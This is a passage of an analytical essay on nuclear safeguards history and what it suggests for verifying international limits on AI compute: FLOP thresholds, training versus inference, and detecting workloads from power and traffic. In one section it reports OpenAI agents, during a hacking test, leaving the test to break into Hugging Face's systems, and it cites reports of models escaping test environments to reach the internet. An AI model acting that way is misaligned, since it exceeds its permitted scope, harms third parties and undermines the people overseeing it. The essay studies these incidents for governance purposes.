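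Measuring the plutonium could not have settled whether India had kept its promise. A nuclear explosive for digging a harbour contains the same material as a bomb and works in the same way, and the promise did not mention explosives. The drafters of the NPT, which India had not joined, foresaw this problem and forbade non-nuclear-weapon states to make nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", so a member cannot defend a nuclear explosion by calling it peaceful.

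Countries that exported nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to Vaynman and Volpe, American diplomats wanted limits on sales of technology for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water production, which they considered the most sensitive areas. Other governments refused formal limits, and the final guidelines asked only for "restraint", which left the group without an agreed line where civilian technology ended. The members did agree to sell civilian nuclear technology only if the buyer accepted international safeguards on it, including inspections.

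### The dispute over reactor-grade plutonium

The consultants of 1946 suggested "denaturing" nuclear fuel by mixing in isotopes that would make it unsuitable for explosives, so that national governments could safely hold it. This works reasonably well for uranium, because a state must re-enrich uranium diluted with uranium-238 before using it in a weapon. Specialists have argued ever since about whether it works for plutonium.

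Power reactors partly denature plutonium as a side effect, because plutonium-240 builds up in their fuel. This isotope gives off about 1,000 neutrons per gram every second. In eight kilograms of plutonium, it emits roughly half a million neutrons a second if it makes up 6% of the material, and about two million if it makes up 24%. Stray neutrons can start the chain reaction too early, which makes the explosion weaker and its size hard to predict. Reactor-grade plutonium also gives off more heat and radiation, so it is harder to handle.

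Some specialists think these difficulties are large enough to matter for safeguards. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, has argued for treating plutonium from long-irradiated fuel less strictly than weapons-grade material. In a 1997 assessment, the United States Department of Energy concluded instead that virtually any mixture of plutonium isotopes could be used to make a weapon. It judged that even a fairly simple design would yield at least a kiloton or so, enough to destroy the centre of a city, and that an advanced nuclear state could build weapons that performed as well as those made from weapons-grade material.

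The American government has also disclosed that in 1962 it successfully tested a device containing reactor-grade plutonium. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the government has not published the isotope mix, and "reactor-grade" then included plutonium with less plutonium-240 than a modern power reactor produces. But the most experienced weapons designers have said that reactor-grade plutonium is usable in weapons, and it would be unwise for inspectors to assume otherwise.

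A low share of plutonium-240 can therefore raise suspicion, but inspectors cannot rule out weapons use just because the share is high.

### Submarine fuel

The exemption for naval fuel comes from paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153. The paragraph covers any military activity that the treaty does not prohibit, which in practice means naval propulsion.

A state that wants to use the exemption must first tell the IAEA about the activity and confirm that it won't use the material in an explosive. The state and the IAEA then make an arrangement identifying, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total amount and composition of the withdrawn material, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The arrangement cannot require the state to share classified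 knowledge of the military activity, and the IAEA has no say over whether the activity is acceptable.

The United States and Britain fuel their submarines with weapons-grade uranium. If a non-nuclear-weapon state did the same, it could lawfully hold enough material for several bombs where inspectors could not measure it. Enrichment level would not separate permitted from forbidden material, and neither would asking whether the use is civilian or military, because the permitted use is military.

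Australia and Brazil both plan to operate nuclear-powered submarines and have opened talks with the IAEA about such arrangements. Under its agreement with the United States and Britain, Australia expects to receive its reactors as sealed units that never need refuelling, and it has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for the submarines. Taking fuel out of a sealed unit would be difficult and would put the submarine out of action. This reassurance depends on the reactor's design and Australia's promises. A country that made its own fuel would have more opportunities to divert some of it between the enrichment plant and the submarine.

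### Weapons research without nuclear material

A state can do much of the work of designing a bomb before it has any uranium or plutonium. Its scientists can test explosives around a core of another metal, develop detonators and simulate the whole device on a computer. None of this leaves traces of enriched uranium for inspectors to collect on a cotton cloth, and much of it has other uses.

The IAEA ran into both problems in Iran. In its final assessment in 2015, it concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated activities relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some had continued until 2009. These activities included work on a type of very precise detonator. Iran said its oil and gas industry needed this type of detonator. The IAEA acknowledged that its civilian and conventional military uses were growing, but still found that Iran's detonators had features relevant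 to a nuclear device.

Inspectors also took swipe samples at Parchin, a military base where the IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives in a large steel chamber. By the time they got in, Iran had done extensive work on the building. The laboratories found two particles of apparently processed natural uranium, too few for the IAEA to conclude that Iran had used nuclear material there.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran restricted specific kinds of weapons research. In Section T, Iran promised not to design, develop, acquire or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices, and not to work on certain detonation systems without approval. This gives the nuclear field at least one precedent for banning a type of computation, but a discouraging one, because the parties never settled how to check compliance. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said in 2017 that the agency's tools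 in this area were limited, and Russia argued that the agency had no mandate there at all.

### How Iraq changed the inspectors' question

Until 1991, the IAEA mostly checked whether the nuclear material a state had declared was still where it should be. Inspectors visited the declared reactors at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found the declared material accounted for. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret enrichment programme with thousands of staff, some of them in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors had no routine access to those buildings because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them.

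Iraq was also ready to divert material that inspectors did know about. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to extract high-enriched uranium from the fuel of its safeguarded research reactors between inspections. The Gulf War interrupted the work.

After the war, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA power to go anywhere in Iraq. Inspectors needed that access to take the swipe samples that revealed electromagnetic enrichment. Swipe sampling could detect traces of the programme years after the work had begun, but nobody had previously had the right to take samples in the relevant buildings.

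In response, the IAEA's governing board confirmed over the following years that inspectors should verify whether a state's declarations are both correct and complete. A declaration is *correct* if the items in it match reality, for example if a drum contains the stated amount of uranium at the stated enrichment. It is *complete* if the state has left nothing out. Most of what Iraq declared was correct, but its declaration was very far from complete.

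The standard agreement already covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not, so the board could establish this principle without a new treaty. The board also reaffirmed the IAEA's right to request special inspections at undeclared places. The duty to provide early design information dates from this period too. The old rule normally let states wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

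In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, in 1990. The IAEA took samples from the equipment and the waste. The isotopes in the waste did not match those in the declared plutonium, and the americium that had built up since separation indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions between 1989 and 1991. The agency could tell from this that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing or what North Korea intended to do with it.

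Inspectors asked to visit two sites where they suspected North Korea had stored waste from the undeclared work. North Korea refused. In April 1993 the board found the discrepancy and the refusal to explain it sufficient grounds to declare North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and report it to the Security Council.

### The Additional Protocol

A special inspection is confrontational, and the IAEA has rarely asked for one. It needed a more routine way to look for undeclared nuclear work. In 1997, its board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can add to its basic safeguards agreement.

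Under the protocol, a state has to declare much more than its nuclear material. It reports its uranium mines, every building on each nuclear site, its plans for the nuclear industry over the next ten years, and its research on the fuel cycle even when no nuclear material is involved. It also reports the manufacture and export of specialised equipment, such as centrifuge rotors. This gives inspectors more statements to compare. If a company makes 5,000 rotors and the state's only enrichment plant has installed 3,000, inspectors can ask where the other 2,000 are.

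Inspectors also get what the IAEA calls *complementary access*. They can visit any place on a declared nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. Elsewhere, they can ask to take environmental samples at a location they choose. The state may shield commercial secrets and other sensitive information, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. The protocol does not allow the IAEA to routinely check every declared item, so the agency needs reasons for what it chooses to check.

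The protocol only partly solves the military side of the problem. It requires states to report research on activities such as enrichment and reprocessing, but not on weapons design. Vaynman and Volpe describe spot checks of conventional military facilities as outside its scope. That is fair as a description of routine practice, but the sampling provision does not exempt military land. Vaynman and Volpe also explain that states could accept such intrusive inspections because nuclear technology is isolated enough from the rest of the economy and the armed forces that inspectors learn little about either.

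The wider range of information led the IAEA to assess each state as a whole instead of judging each facility separately. It now considers the state's imports, its scientists' publications, satellite images and information from other governments. Analysts identify the ways the state could get weapons material, such as secretly enriching its own uranium or diverting used fuel to a hidden reprocessing plant, and look for signs of each.

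For a state without the protocol, a good annual result is that its *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For a state with the protocol in force, the IAEA can extend that conclusion to all of the state's nuclear material once it has found no indication of undeclared material or activities. This broader conclusion is a judgement based on evidence, because nobody can measure the absence of a hidden plant.

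Russia and several other countries objected to this approach in the early 2010s. They feared that it would make safeguards subjective and let the intelligence services of a few countries steer the inspectors. The IAEA replied that it checks outside information before acting on it and that its objectives are technical. The objection has not gone away, and it points to a real drawback of the method. Two laboratories can independently measure the enrichment of a sample, but two analysts given the same satellite photographs and purchase records might reach different conclusions, which gives the state concerned more room to call the result political.

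### Iran and the loss of access

Iran is now the hardest case for both the physical marks and the rules. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. The full stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. No other non-nuclear-weapon member of the NPT has accumulated uranium enriched to that level.

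Iran's stockpile of 440 kilograms of 60% uranium is hard to explain by civilian use. Such uranium can serve in research reactors and in the production of medical isotopes, the use Iran gave when it began making it, so the Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* goes slightly too far in stating that it "has no peaceful purpose". But Iran's research reactor in Tehran runs on 20% fuel, and isotope production needs far less 60% uranium than Iran has. It is more plausible that Iran wanted to be able to build a weapon quickly, or wanted other governments to know that it could.

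Neither of these amounts to a decision to build a bomb. IAEA head Rafael Grossi has warned that Iran's stock of enriched uranium could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to make them, but he added that this does not mean Iran has a weapon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

The IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks began, because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places. The board also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. As in North Korea, the breach finding was based on unexplained material and sites.

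The June 2025 bombing and Iran's response then cut off most of the inspectors' access. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location, but the IAEA reported in June 2026 that inspectors had recently been able to visit only the Bushehr power plant. The agency said it could no longer verify the size of the uranium stockpile, the number of centrifuges, or whether Iran had stopped enrichment, reprocessing and work related to heavy water. Separately, it said it could give no credible assurance about undeclared material until Iran resumed applying the Additional Protocol, which Iran had stopped doing in February 2021.

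Little had changed by 13 November, when the IAEA circulated its next report. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes Grossi as saying that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". Inspectors could not locate the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% or another 8,599.6 kilograms at lower enrichments. The Times of Israel adds that the IAEA did not know the exact location of one enrichment plant that Iran had declared, or whether it contained nuclear material. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing started.

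Satellite images are a poor substitute for access. Early in 2026, the IAEA saw regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, and activity at the Natanz and Fordow enrichment sites. The agency said that without access it could not confirm "the nature and the purpose of the activities", according to the Los Angeles Times. Trucks could be moving uranium, clearing rubble or sealing the tunnels. Uranium keeps its isotopic mark underground, so inspectors could still identify the material if they reached it. But if some were missing, they would struggle to tell whether Iran had moved it or the bombing had scattered it.

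After an event such as an attack or an earthquake, Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to send the IAEA a special report on where its nuclear material is and what condition it is in. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* quotes the IAEA as calling such a report "indispensable" for any assurance that the material remains in peaceful use. Iran has not provided one for the bombed sites. It told the IAEA in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". According to The Business Times, its government also argues that the United States and Israel have used the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes.

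The IAEA replies that the agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. The board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. Iran's security concern has some basis, because its enemies have bombed the places that inspectors need to visit. But the effect on verification is the same whether Iran is protecting the uranium from attack or hiding it to build a weapon. Under the rules, the IAEA can report that it has no assurance without deciding which explanation is true, but it cannot force Iran to let inspectors in.

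### How much comes from the marks

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. Safeguards explain only part of this. Alliances, sanctions, the cost of a weapons programme and pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union also discouraged states from building a bomb, and their effects are hard to separate from those of inspection.

The safeguards system separates permitted from forbidden activity mostly by rules. Enriching uranium to 60%, separating plutonium and running a submarine on weapons-grade uranium do not in themselves breach the NPT. Each becomes a violation when a state conceals it, fails to account for the material or has promised not to do it. India's explosion shows the effect of a missing rule. Everyone knew what had happened, but the suppliers could not point to a clause that plainly forbade it.

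Inspectors expose false declarations mainly through physical marks. North Korea could falsify its accounts, but it could not change the amount of americium in its waste. Without evidence of this kind, the IAEA could not check whether a state had met its duty to make a correct and complete declaration. The marks are weaker on completeness, because inspectors have to know where to look. Their measurements at Iran's enrichment plants became useful only after others had pointed them to the sites. An Iranian exile group drew public attention to Natanz in 2002, and Western intelligence agencies had found Fordow before Iran admitted to it in 2009.

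An agreement on AI chips could adopt the nuclear rules with few changes. Governments could declare their data centres, report what the chips in them are doing, and accept that an unexplained cluster counts as a violation. It would be harder to find an equivalent of americium, a by-product of nuclear work that the operator cannot alter and an inspector can measure years later.

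## What would count as forbidden use of AI compute?

Negotiators would have to decide what computing to forbid before inspectors could look for physical signs of it. The NPT bans most states from making a specific object, the nuclear explosive device. AI has no single equivalent object. Existing rules and proposals instead separate permitted from forbidden computing by who the customer is, how large a training run is, whether the computing is for training or inference, or what a model's output contains.

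### Military and civilian customers

The rule closest to the supposed nuclear line would let data centres serve civilians but not armed forces. American export law has long had a similar rule, requiring companies to get a licence to sell many goods to military buyers in China. But when the United States restricted advanced AI chips in 2022, it required licences for sales to any buyer in China, partly because officials doubted they could keep chips sold to civilians from helping the army.

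The American military's use of AI shows how much ordinary work a line based on who the customer is would cover. In December 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a platform where its staff can use commercial AI models. The first was a version of Google's Gemini, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a second model two months later, and the Department of War added a government version of Grok at the end of August. By then, more than 1.7 million of its roughly 3 million staff had used the platform. Graham (2026) reported a further rise in September in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

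Much of this use is office work. The Department of War's examples for Grok include market research by purchasing staff and supply chain management. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a chatbot that tells army recruiters which waiver an applicant needs. It also describes a tool, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. If a military purchasing officer and a supermarket buyer send similar questions to the same model, the chips do the same arithmetic for both.

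Inspectors might still be able to tell military from civilian work by where it runs. According to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the department has agreed with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to run AI on its classified networks. Security rules keep such work apart from that of other customers, so a server's location, owner and network connections may be good evidence that it serves the military. But this evidence would not help inspectors identify a military office that used an ordinary commercial account.

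A company might also train a model for civilian sale and license it to an army a year later. Uranium enriched for a power station needs more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, and inspectors have a chance to detect that work. But an army may be able to use a civilian model with little or no extra training.

The AI company Anthropic has drawn a narrower line by restricting only some military uses. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that in February 2026 the company refused to remove restrictions on using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld that decision in September. By Anthropic's count, around 500 federal, state and local government organisations use Claude.

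Anthropic's restrictions match what people fear from military AI more closely than a ban on military customers would. A customer ban would stop the recruiters' chatbot but let a civilian company develop a model that could help someone attack a power grid. But to enforce Anthropic's restrictions, a foreign inspector would have to learn what the army did with the model's answers, and the evidence for that would be in the weapons and surveillance systems, not in the data centre.

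### Training above a compute threshold

A compute threshold applies to any training run that uses more than a set number of FLOP, whoever the customer is. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that models trained with more have "high impact capabilities" and requires their developers to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, but it does not forbid the training runs. The United States also had a reporting threshold, under an executive order that the Trump administration revoked in January 2025.

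Some researchers want to turn thresholds into limits agreed between states. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how countries might check that no known data centre is carrying out a training run above an agreed size. They chose this goal partly because it is easy to break down into technical problems. They suggest that an agreement might ideally depend on a *safety case*, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe to build, but they think the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for that. They treat the size of a run as a rough stand-in for risk.

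Of all the candidate lines, this one has the most direct physical meaning. A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb for the cost of a conventional training run is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens requires about 10²⁵ FLOP. Each operation takes time on a chip and uses electricity.

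Chips operate the same way before and after a run passes 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector who measured a rack at one moment would at best learn how fast it was computing. To learn the total, the inspector would have to add up months of computation and know which chips had contributed to the same model. Ten sites might reach 10²⁵ FLOP together by supplying 10²⁴ each. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state hiding a large run would spread it across many places, so verifiers might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

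The threshold's meaning also changes over time. Ansari reports that the computation used to train leading AI systems has doubled about every six months, while the European threshold has stayed the same. Developers are also learning to get the same ability from less computation. The next table combines Ansari's growth rate with an illustrative assumption that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year.

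| Years since the rule began | Largest training run | Run needed to match a model that first took 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10²⁴ |

The two trends require opposite corrections. If the threshold is meant to identify only the few most advanced models, regulators have to keep raising it, because more and more developers will cross it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. But regulators have to keep lowering the threshold if it is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger. In the table, a developer who stayed just below 10²⁵ FLOP in the third year could build a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. The AI Act allows regulators to update the threshold but gives no formula for doing so.

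Nuclear rules have much less of this problem. The IAEA's 20% line for enriched uranium is also a convention, but uranium enriched to 4% is as useless for a bomb now as it was in 1945, and no bomb design will change that. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* treats algorithmic efficiency as a separate problem from cheating, because a country could obey a compute limit exactly and still end up with a model the limit was meant to prevent.

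### Training and inference

Governments that wanted to slow AI development might prefer to forbid training and allow inference. Companies would stop making more capable models, but hospitals and offices could keep using the ones they had. Scher and Thiergart discuss supporting such a rule with chips that can only do inference and with limits on how fast data can move between groups of chips.

In conventional training, this line matches a real physical difference. Each round of training goes roughly as follows.

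1. The model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token from the ones before it.
2. Software compares the predictions with the actual text and calculates the error.
3. The chips work backwards through the model to find how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. These values are called *gradients*.
4. The chips combine their gradients, which means sending large amounts of data to one another.
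5. Software adjusts every parameter slightly, and the next round begins.

Inference uses only the prediction in the first step. The model produces one token, adds it to the text and predicts the next. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards takes about four more, which gives the six in the rule of thumb for training. Training also needs more memory for each parameter and usually much more communication between chips.

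Reinforcement learning, now a standard part of making leading models, mixes the two kinds of work, for example when a developer uses it to improve a model's programming ability.

1. The developer collects programming problems and writes a test for each.
2. The model writes, say, 16 solutions to one problem. This is inference, the same process that serves paying customers.
3. The tests score each solution, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For work that a test cannot mark, such as an essay, a second model may do the scoring, which is also inference.
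4. Software compares each score with the average. If four solutions pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25.
5. The chips calculate gradients that will make the solutions with positive numbers more likely and the others less likely, and software adjusts the parameters.
6. The machines that write solutions receive the updated model, and the cycle repeats with new problems.

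Only the fifth step looks like conventional training. Developers may skip it for the whole batch if all 16 solutions pass or all fail, because every score then equals the average and there is nothing to learn.

Inference's share of the total depends on how many attempts the developer trains the model on and on whether one counts operations or time. In the simplest accounting, generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes another six. Each operation also takes longer on average during generation, because the model produces tokens one after another and the chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. The last column of the next table assumes that the chips complete four times as many operations per second when training on tokens as when generating them.

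| Attempts the developer learns from | Inference as a share of operations | Inference as a share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 57% |
| Half | 40% | 73% |
| One in five | 63% | 87% |

These are worked examples, not measurements, and they leave out scoring. Developers rarely publish the real split. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* states that most of reinforcement learning consists of generating and scoring attempts, but gives no measured share. That may be false for some runs if compute is counted in operations, but it is quite plausible if compute is counted in chip time, which matters more to someone watching a data centre.

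A ban on training would therefore have to specify whether having a model write 16 solutions to a programming problem counts as training. If it doesn't, a large part of the forbidden process would be legal. If it does, two racks could run the same model on the same problem and only one use would be illegal, because a developer plans to train on that rack's output while the other rack's output goes to a waiting customer.

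The preamble to the AI Act takes the broader view, counting computation for activities intended to improve a model before release, including the generation of artificial training data. This is sensible for a law that relies on developers' own records, but it makes the count depend on intent. A company might save a chatbot's answers in March and decide in September to train on them. The chips were doing ordinary inference in March, and their activity then could not show that the answers would later become training data.

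The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful for judging danger. Many models give better answers when they use more computation per question, so a country could gain some ability from inference alone. Scher and Thiergart focus on the initial, largest phase of training but acknowledge that future agreements may need to cover inference or *post-training*, the later stages that include reinforcement learning.

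### Dangerous and harmless content

A rule about content would come closest to targeting the harm itself. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* points out that a nuclear weapon causes damage directly, while a released AI model causes it later, when someone uses the model to develop a biological weapon or attack infrastructure. AI companies already apply rules of this kind by training their models to refuse certain requests and running filters to catch others. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verifiers could use similar filters.

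AI chips handle every subject in much the same way. A model turns a question into numbers, multiplies them by its parameters and turns the result back into text. For a conventional model with 70 billion parameters, a 500-token answer takes about 2 × 70 billion × 500, or 7 × 10¹³ operations, whether it explains the offside rule or a way to break into a bank. Some models send different tokens through different groups of parameters, so the pattern of activity can vary a little with the subject. But the amount of work stays about the same, and an observer would need detailed knowledge of the model to interpret the pattern.

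Someone who can read the text can tell forbidden use from permitted use much more easily. A company that runs a chatbot receives its customers' questions and can filter them. A foreign inspector would need similar access to conversations that customers and governments have good reasons to keep private.

Even being able to read the text is not enough to tell what is dangerous, because an engineer defending a network asks many of the same questions as a person planning to attack it. In MeriTalk's report, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gives a military example. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment records and deployment plans, and someone asks it which units are most likely to have trouble in the next 60 days. The question is routine for a logistics officer, but the answer would give an enemy a list of weaknesses that no single document contained.

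### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks using software tools, could hack. During the test, which nobody had thought of as an attack, the agents used the computing they were given to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

None of the four lines would have separated this attack from permitted work while it was happening. OpenAI is a civilian company and was testing models, not training them, so neither a ban on military customers nor a limit on training would have applied. A ban on hacking content would have applied to the whole test, not just the attack, and would have stopped developers from finding out how dangerous their models are. The attack was wrong because the agents went outside the test and Hugging Face had not agreed to be a target.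 Both facts concern permission, and the arithmetic in OpenAI's data centre would have been of the same kind with or without it.

In their *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Minval Politika republished, Panda and LaRoche mention recent reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that advanced models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. They call the significance of these incidents ambiguous because none has yet caused large-scale damage. States might sensibly ignore accidents of this size in an agreement and concentrate on large, deliberate projects. But if governments want an agreement to prevent harm by AI agents, they can't assume that the harm will start with a forbidden type of computation.

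### Does an arbitrary line matter?

Some critics think drawing a line is hard for a more basic reason than measurement. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear weapons have binary strategic value, since a country either has one or does not, and even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat it. In this view, AI's value is continuous and, like that of aircraft carriers or electricity, depends on how good the technology is and how well a country uses it.

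If so, no amount of computing marks the point where a country goes from not having AI to having it. A country just below any limit would have almost the same power as one just above it. The essay concludes that governments should give up on an "IAEA for AI" and use standards bodies and existing regulators, such as those for aviation and medicines. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) also argue for governing AI at home before aiming for international frameworks.

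The contrast is real but less sharp than the essay makes it. Iran gained bargaining power from a stock of 60% enriched uranium without building a bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union would hardly have negotiated over thousands of warheads if only the first one mattered. AI Frontiers also accepts a possible exception for AI, though it regards the idea as unproven. Superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage over everyone else.

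If AI's value really does rise smoothly, inspectors could also tolerate fairly large errors. A country that exceeded a training limit by 10% would gain only a slightly better model, whereas eight kilograms of missing plutonium may give a country its first bomb. This wouldn't reassure people who want limits because they fear a sudden jump in ability. *Proving the Negative* adds that if a large enough lead might be decisive, the leading country has less reason to accept monitoring at all.

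Defenders of AI limits can reply that arms control has often relied on arbitrary lines. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, though a missile with a range of 490 kilometres is not much less dangerous. Negotiators chose the limits so that each side would know which missiles it had given up.

Negotiators have also narrowed a ban to what they could verify. In early 1963, as *Proving the Negative* recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to support a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty was acceptable, not the results of scientific calculation. The two sides failed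 to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is good evidence that states will accept a limit that doesn't exactly match the danger. But the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and went on developing weapons for decades. A ban on very large training runs might similarly stop the most visible work while encouraging developers to get more from smaller runs and from inference.

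A later treaty is a closer match for a compute threshold. In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The exact number had no special significance and didn't need any. The dispute that followed was about measurement. During the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, while scientists argued over how to estimate the size of an explosion from the size of its tremor, which depends on the local rock. In 1988 each side let the other measure an explosion at its own test site. Panda's essay with McKeon calls these tests the Joint Verification Experiments. The treaty came into force in 1990.

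The 150-kiloton limit had two advantages that a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP lacks. The damage a kiloton does stays the same from year to year, and a large underground explosion produces seismic waves that other countries can record without permission. A training run uses electricity, gives off heat and moves data between chips, but none of these signs is as distinctive.

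## Can outside measurements show what a data centre is running?

Researchers can often distinguish training from inference by measuring a chip's power use, memory and communication, without seeing any code or data. They call this workload classification. In recent experiments they have been right more than 95% of the time, though less often against some deliberate attempts to disguise the work. Whether that is accurate enough for an agreement between states depends on how rare forbidden work is and how many false alarms inspectors can investigate.

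In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud companies classify their customers' work to help governments enforce AI rules. They interviewed six companies and found that these often already collect the measurements needed for this, because they use them to maintain and improve their services. A cloud company that suspects a customer can trust its own instruments. But under an agreement between states, the company running the data centre might itself be hiding something, so inspectors would need instruments that it could not tamper with.

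### What an observer can measure

The simplest evidence is how many chips a customer uses, how they are connected and how long the customer uses them. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs to need tens of thousands of AI chips with very fast connections between them. A popular chatbot may need just as many chips, but its owner can split them into small groups in different cities, each running its own copy of the model. A huge, tightly connected cluster therefore suggests training, though its owner could also use it to run models for users.

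Chip-hours are better for ruling work out. Suppose a customer rents 2,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can complete at most 10¹⁵ operations per second. Even if the chips never pause, they can complete only about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the European Union's threshold. The customer therefore could not have trained a model above the threshold on those chips alone in that month, though it might have done part of a larger run that continued elsewhere.

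Training and inference differ in how their power draw changes over time. In conventional training, thousands of chips calculate gradients in sync at high power, draw less while they exchange the results, then start the next round. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which this cycle takes about a second and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. Inference has no such shared cycle, because customers' requests arrive at different times and vary in length.

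The total power draw of a cluster varies in proportion to the number of chips when their fluctuations are synchronised, but only with the square root of that number when they are independent, so the difference grows with the size of the cluster. If 10,000 chips all increase their draw by 100 watts at the same moment, the site's draw jumps by a million watts. If each chip instead fluctuates independently by about 100 watts, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically varies by only about 10,000 watts.

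Traffic between chips differs for a related reason. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a full set of gradients takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per value, while a 500-token answer takes up about two kilobytes as text. Heim and colleagues also expected a large training run to exchange little data with the internet, whereas a chatbot receives questions and sends answers all day. The difference in traffic between chips is smaller within a small group of chips, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip and its parts have to communicate during inference too.

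How much an inspector can see of this traffic depends on where they tap it. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the connections between individual chips would be very difficult to tap because they carry terabytes per second. Connections between servers carry roughly 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to tap, but they show an inspector less of what each chip is doing.

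The chips can also report how busy their arithmetic cores are and how fast they read from memory. The cores usually limit the speed of training, so they stay busy at a fairly steady rate. When a model generates an answer, memory is usually the limit, and the cores are idle more of the time. Training also keeps more values in memory, commonly about 16 bytes per parameter compared with two for inference. But an inference server may fill its spare memory with the stored context of customers' conversations, so total memory use by itself is weak evidence of training.

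All these contrasts fade in reinforcement learning while the model is generating its attempts.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

Many accounts of workload classification ultimately rely on a dataset from the MIT SuperCloud, a university computing cluster. Ansari cites it for the claim that software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy, but the original experiments did not test that.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, ran 3,430 jobs and labelled each with the neural network it was training, one of 26 variants from ten families such as U-Net for images and BERT for language. They then built software to identify the variant using about a minute of readings from seven sensors on each GPU, including power, temperature and memory use. Their best accuracy was 93%. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low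 Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, reached 95% by using averages from the whole recording instead of a single minute.

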